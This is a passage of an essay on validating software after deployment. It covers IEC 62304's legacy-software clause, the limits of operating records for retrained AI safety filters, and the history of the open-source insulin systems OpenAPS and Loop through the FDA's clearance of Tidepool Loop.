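IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) amended IEC 62304, an international standard for medical device software, to add a clause on "legacy software." It defines this as software that a manufacturer legally put on the market and still sells, but that lacks enough objective evidence to show its development met the current standard.

The manufacturer first assesses the risks, including those that complaints and incidents have revealed since the product went on sale. It then does a gap analysis, comparing the records it has with those the standard requires. It may not have to fill every gap. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, the two analyses determine which of the standard's activities the manufacturer must carry out. A missing test of the dose calculation would matter far more than a missing plan from 2009. The manufacturer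 always needs records of tests on the complete software. Finally, it writes down which version it is keeping in use and why that is justified.

This is a sensible way to treat a device that has worked for years, since reconstructing every old document would be expensive and make few patients safer. But people may also be tempted to abuse it. In a Jama Software webinar about the standard's planned second edition, a speaker said the clause had "to some extent been used to cheat".

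Kaestner's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* lists three situations in which the clause can apply: the manufacturer developed the device before the current version of the standard, a new function turned ordinary software into a medical device, or regulators widened the definition of a device. None of these covers a filter that an engineer recently added to a product without review. If that change needed FDA clearance, writing a rationale afterwards doesn't replace the clearance.

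### Why a record of use transfers poorly to AI

Suppose the furnace's cut-off were an AI model that monitors the flame, and its vendor retrained it every two months. Across the hundred furnaces, each version would have to act about 67 times. If it never failed, that record would support a failure rate below about 4.5%. The count would restart with each new version, so the record could never support level 2 on this schedule.

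With conventional software, an engineer can sometimes apply an earlier version's operating record to an updated version by showing that the update didn't change the relevant code. The nuclear regulators accept experience with a different version only after an analysis of this kind. Retraining can change numbers throughout a neural network, so there may be no unchanged part on which to base such an analysis.

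The company may not even know there was an update. The regulators, who say their positions also apply to machine learning, want operators to make sure a changed program isn't mistaken for an identical version. That is difficult for a customer who uses a model over the internet and sees only its answers. Those answers can change within weeks, as they did in the repeated biology tests.

New inputs cause trouble even if the model stays the same. If a share a of crisis messages are plainly worded and the rest are indirect, a filter's overall miss rate is

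M = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are its miss rates on plain and indirect messages. Suppose these are 1% and 30%. In an app where 95% of crisis messages are plain, the filter misses about 2.5% overall. In another app where half are indirect, it misses 15.5%, although nobody has altered it. This is why IEC insists on the same relative frequency of inputs. For a valve controller with a few dozen possible inputs, an engineer can check that. Nobody can list the messages that people will type into a chatbot.

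Assessing a safeguard's record also means asking who would have noticed a failure. Operators know that a furnace's cut-off failed if the furnace overheats, but if a crisis filter misses a user in crisis, that user may just close the app, and the failure won't appear in the record.

The operating record is still useful because old complaints and incidents make good test cases. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software gives operating experience about the same weight as a test. Operating experience can add to other evidence, but it doesn't show that the design is good and is never enough alone.

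### Open-source insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin for life, and too much can put them in a coma within hours. Many wear a pump that delivers a steady background dose and a sensor that reads their glucose every few minutes. In the mid-2010s, before any American company sold a system that automatically raised and lowered the background dose, some patients and their relatives wrote software to do it and published the code. This is a well-documented case of software being validated after people had started using it, though it is mostly conventional control software rather than AI.

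The developers knew that a bug could kill them or their children, so they built in limits. OpenAPS, the first of these systems, capped the rate at which the pump could deliver background insulin. It changed that rate only for a limited time, typically half an hour, so a failure would leave the pump in a safe state. If the controller's battery died, for example, the temporary rate would run out and the pump would return to the rate the user and their doctor had programmed.

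The most extra insulin the pump can deliver after losing contact is

E = (c − b) × t,

where c is the capped rate, b is the normal rate and t is the time left. With a cap of 4 units an hour, a normal rate of 1 and half an hour left, E is 1.5 units. In someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, that means a drop of about 75. Starting from 250, the person would be fine. Starting from 120, they could end up dangerously low.

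The time limit does not protect against a false reading. If the sensor wrongly reports high glucose, the software keeps renewing the high rate, and only the caps limit it.

### The FDA's warning

The FDA (2019) warned patients on 17 May 2019 against using diabetes devices it had not authorised. It had received a report of a patient who received an insulin overdose from such a system and needed medical attention. According to *FDA warns against using ‘hacked’ diabetes devices* (Kirsh, 2019), the patient's sensor was authorised, but an unauthorised algorithm converted its signal into a glucose value, and an unauthorised dosing system acted on that value.

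The FDA was concerned about combinations of devices that nobody had evaluated together, and the overdose it cited fits that concern well. The report shows that an overdose can happen. It is weak evidence about how dangerous the software was in general, because nobody knew how many people used these systems or how many overdoses went unreported.

Ordinary treatment was not safe either. JDRF, a diabetes charity, called the warning "not unexpected" and pointed out that most people with type 1 diabetes don't reach their glucose goals. It said a growing number of people had benefited from do-it-yourself systems.

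### Studies of systems already in use

At first there was little good evidence for that either. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* cites a search that found six observational studies, two case reports and one anecdotal study, all favourable. The studies were small and relied on users' own reports.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop, another open-source system. The share of time their glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 67% to 73% over six months. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from the extra attention people give a new system.

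The CREATE trial in New Zealand, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, provided that comparison. It randomly assigned 97 people to either an open-source system or a pump and sensor without the automation. After 24 weeks, the open-source group spent about 14 percentage points more time in the target range, or nearly three and a half hours more a day. Everyone knew which treatment they were getting, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference in sensor readings.

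A trial of this size provides much less evidence about rare disasters. If about half of the participants used the open-source system, they provided roughly 22 years of use in total. Even if a particular harm never occurred in that time, this would only be evidence that it happens to each person less than about once every seven years. The 558 people in the Loop study provided about 279 years of use, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that happens to each user once every 93 years on average, provided that users report it. The two studies' results can't simply be added together, because CREATE tested a different program from Loop.

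### The clearance of Tidepool Loop

Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb originally developed Loop. According to Stanford Health Care, the nonprofit Tidepool announced in 2018 that it would seek FDA clearance for a version of the app. The FDA (2023) cleared that version, Tidepool Loop, on 23 January 2023, 767 days after the application. Tidepool Loop is available by prescription to people aged six and over (ACP, *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing*, 2023).

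The application used data from the observational study of Loop, including sensor readings, insulin doses and weekly surveys about adverse events, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that summarises FDA clearances. Years of unauthorised use therefore helped to get the software authorised, but only because the study had collected the data systematically.

The cleared app also has a precise dosing rule. It forecasts the user's glucose for the next six hours and compares the forecast with a minimum. For the first three hours, the minimum is a safety limit that the user sets. According to Innolitics, it then rises to the middle of the user's target range by the sixth hour. With a limit of 80 and a target range of 100 to 120, the minimum rises from 80 to 110. A forecast of 85 is acceptable two hours ahead but not six hours ahead, when insulin given now will have finished acting. A tester can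 check a rule like this with a table of forecasts and expected doses.

The FDA cleared Tidepool's app for use with compatible devices, but not the copies of Loop that people had already built at home. In terms of the procedure above, Tidepool rebuilt the software instead of keeping it. The drawback was that anyone who wanted the official version had to wait, because no compatible pump was on the market when the clearance came, according to MedTech Dive. Later changes should be easier. Tidepool's chief executive told T1D Exchange that the company had agreed with the FDA on steps for adding new sensors and pumps without a new application.

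### How far the insulin example generalises

The case for informal work is strong here. Patients built a tool for controlling their diabetes that companies weren't yet selling, and it worked well when researchers later ran a proper trial. If regulators had deleted every copy in 2019, many people would have gone back to worse control of their diabetes.

Nobody runs a randomised trial of a home-made system that people abandoned after a month. Imagine 100 informal projects, of which 20 are sound. If half of the sound ones and only one of the others become popular enough to study, researchers will find that 10 out of 11 work, even though only 20 of the original 100 do.

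The participants were also a selected group. Lum and colleagues report that participants' average HbA1c, a measure of glucose over the past few months, was 6.8% before they started Loop. Many adults with diabetes aim for less than 7%, so the typical participant was already doing well. Such people may be better than most at spotting a fault. They also have less room to improve, which may partly explain why the gain was smaller than in CREATE. Selection can therefore make a system look both safer and less beneficial than it would be for everyone.

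These users also got frequent feedback, which most people who add safeguards to AI systems lack. A new glucose reading arrived every few minutes, so they could see whether the software was working, and they had strong reason to check because they or their children were at risk. The engineer who wrote the health company's "mg" filter saw none of the replies it damaged, and the first complaint came after 18 months.
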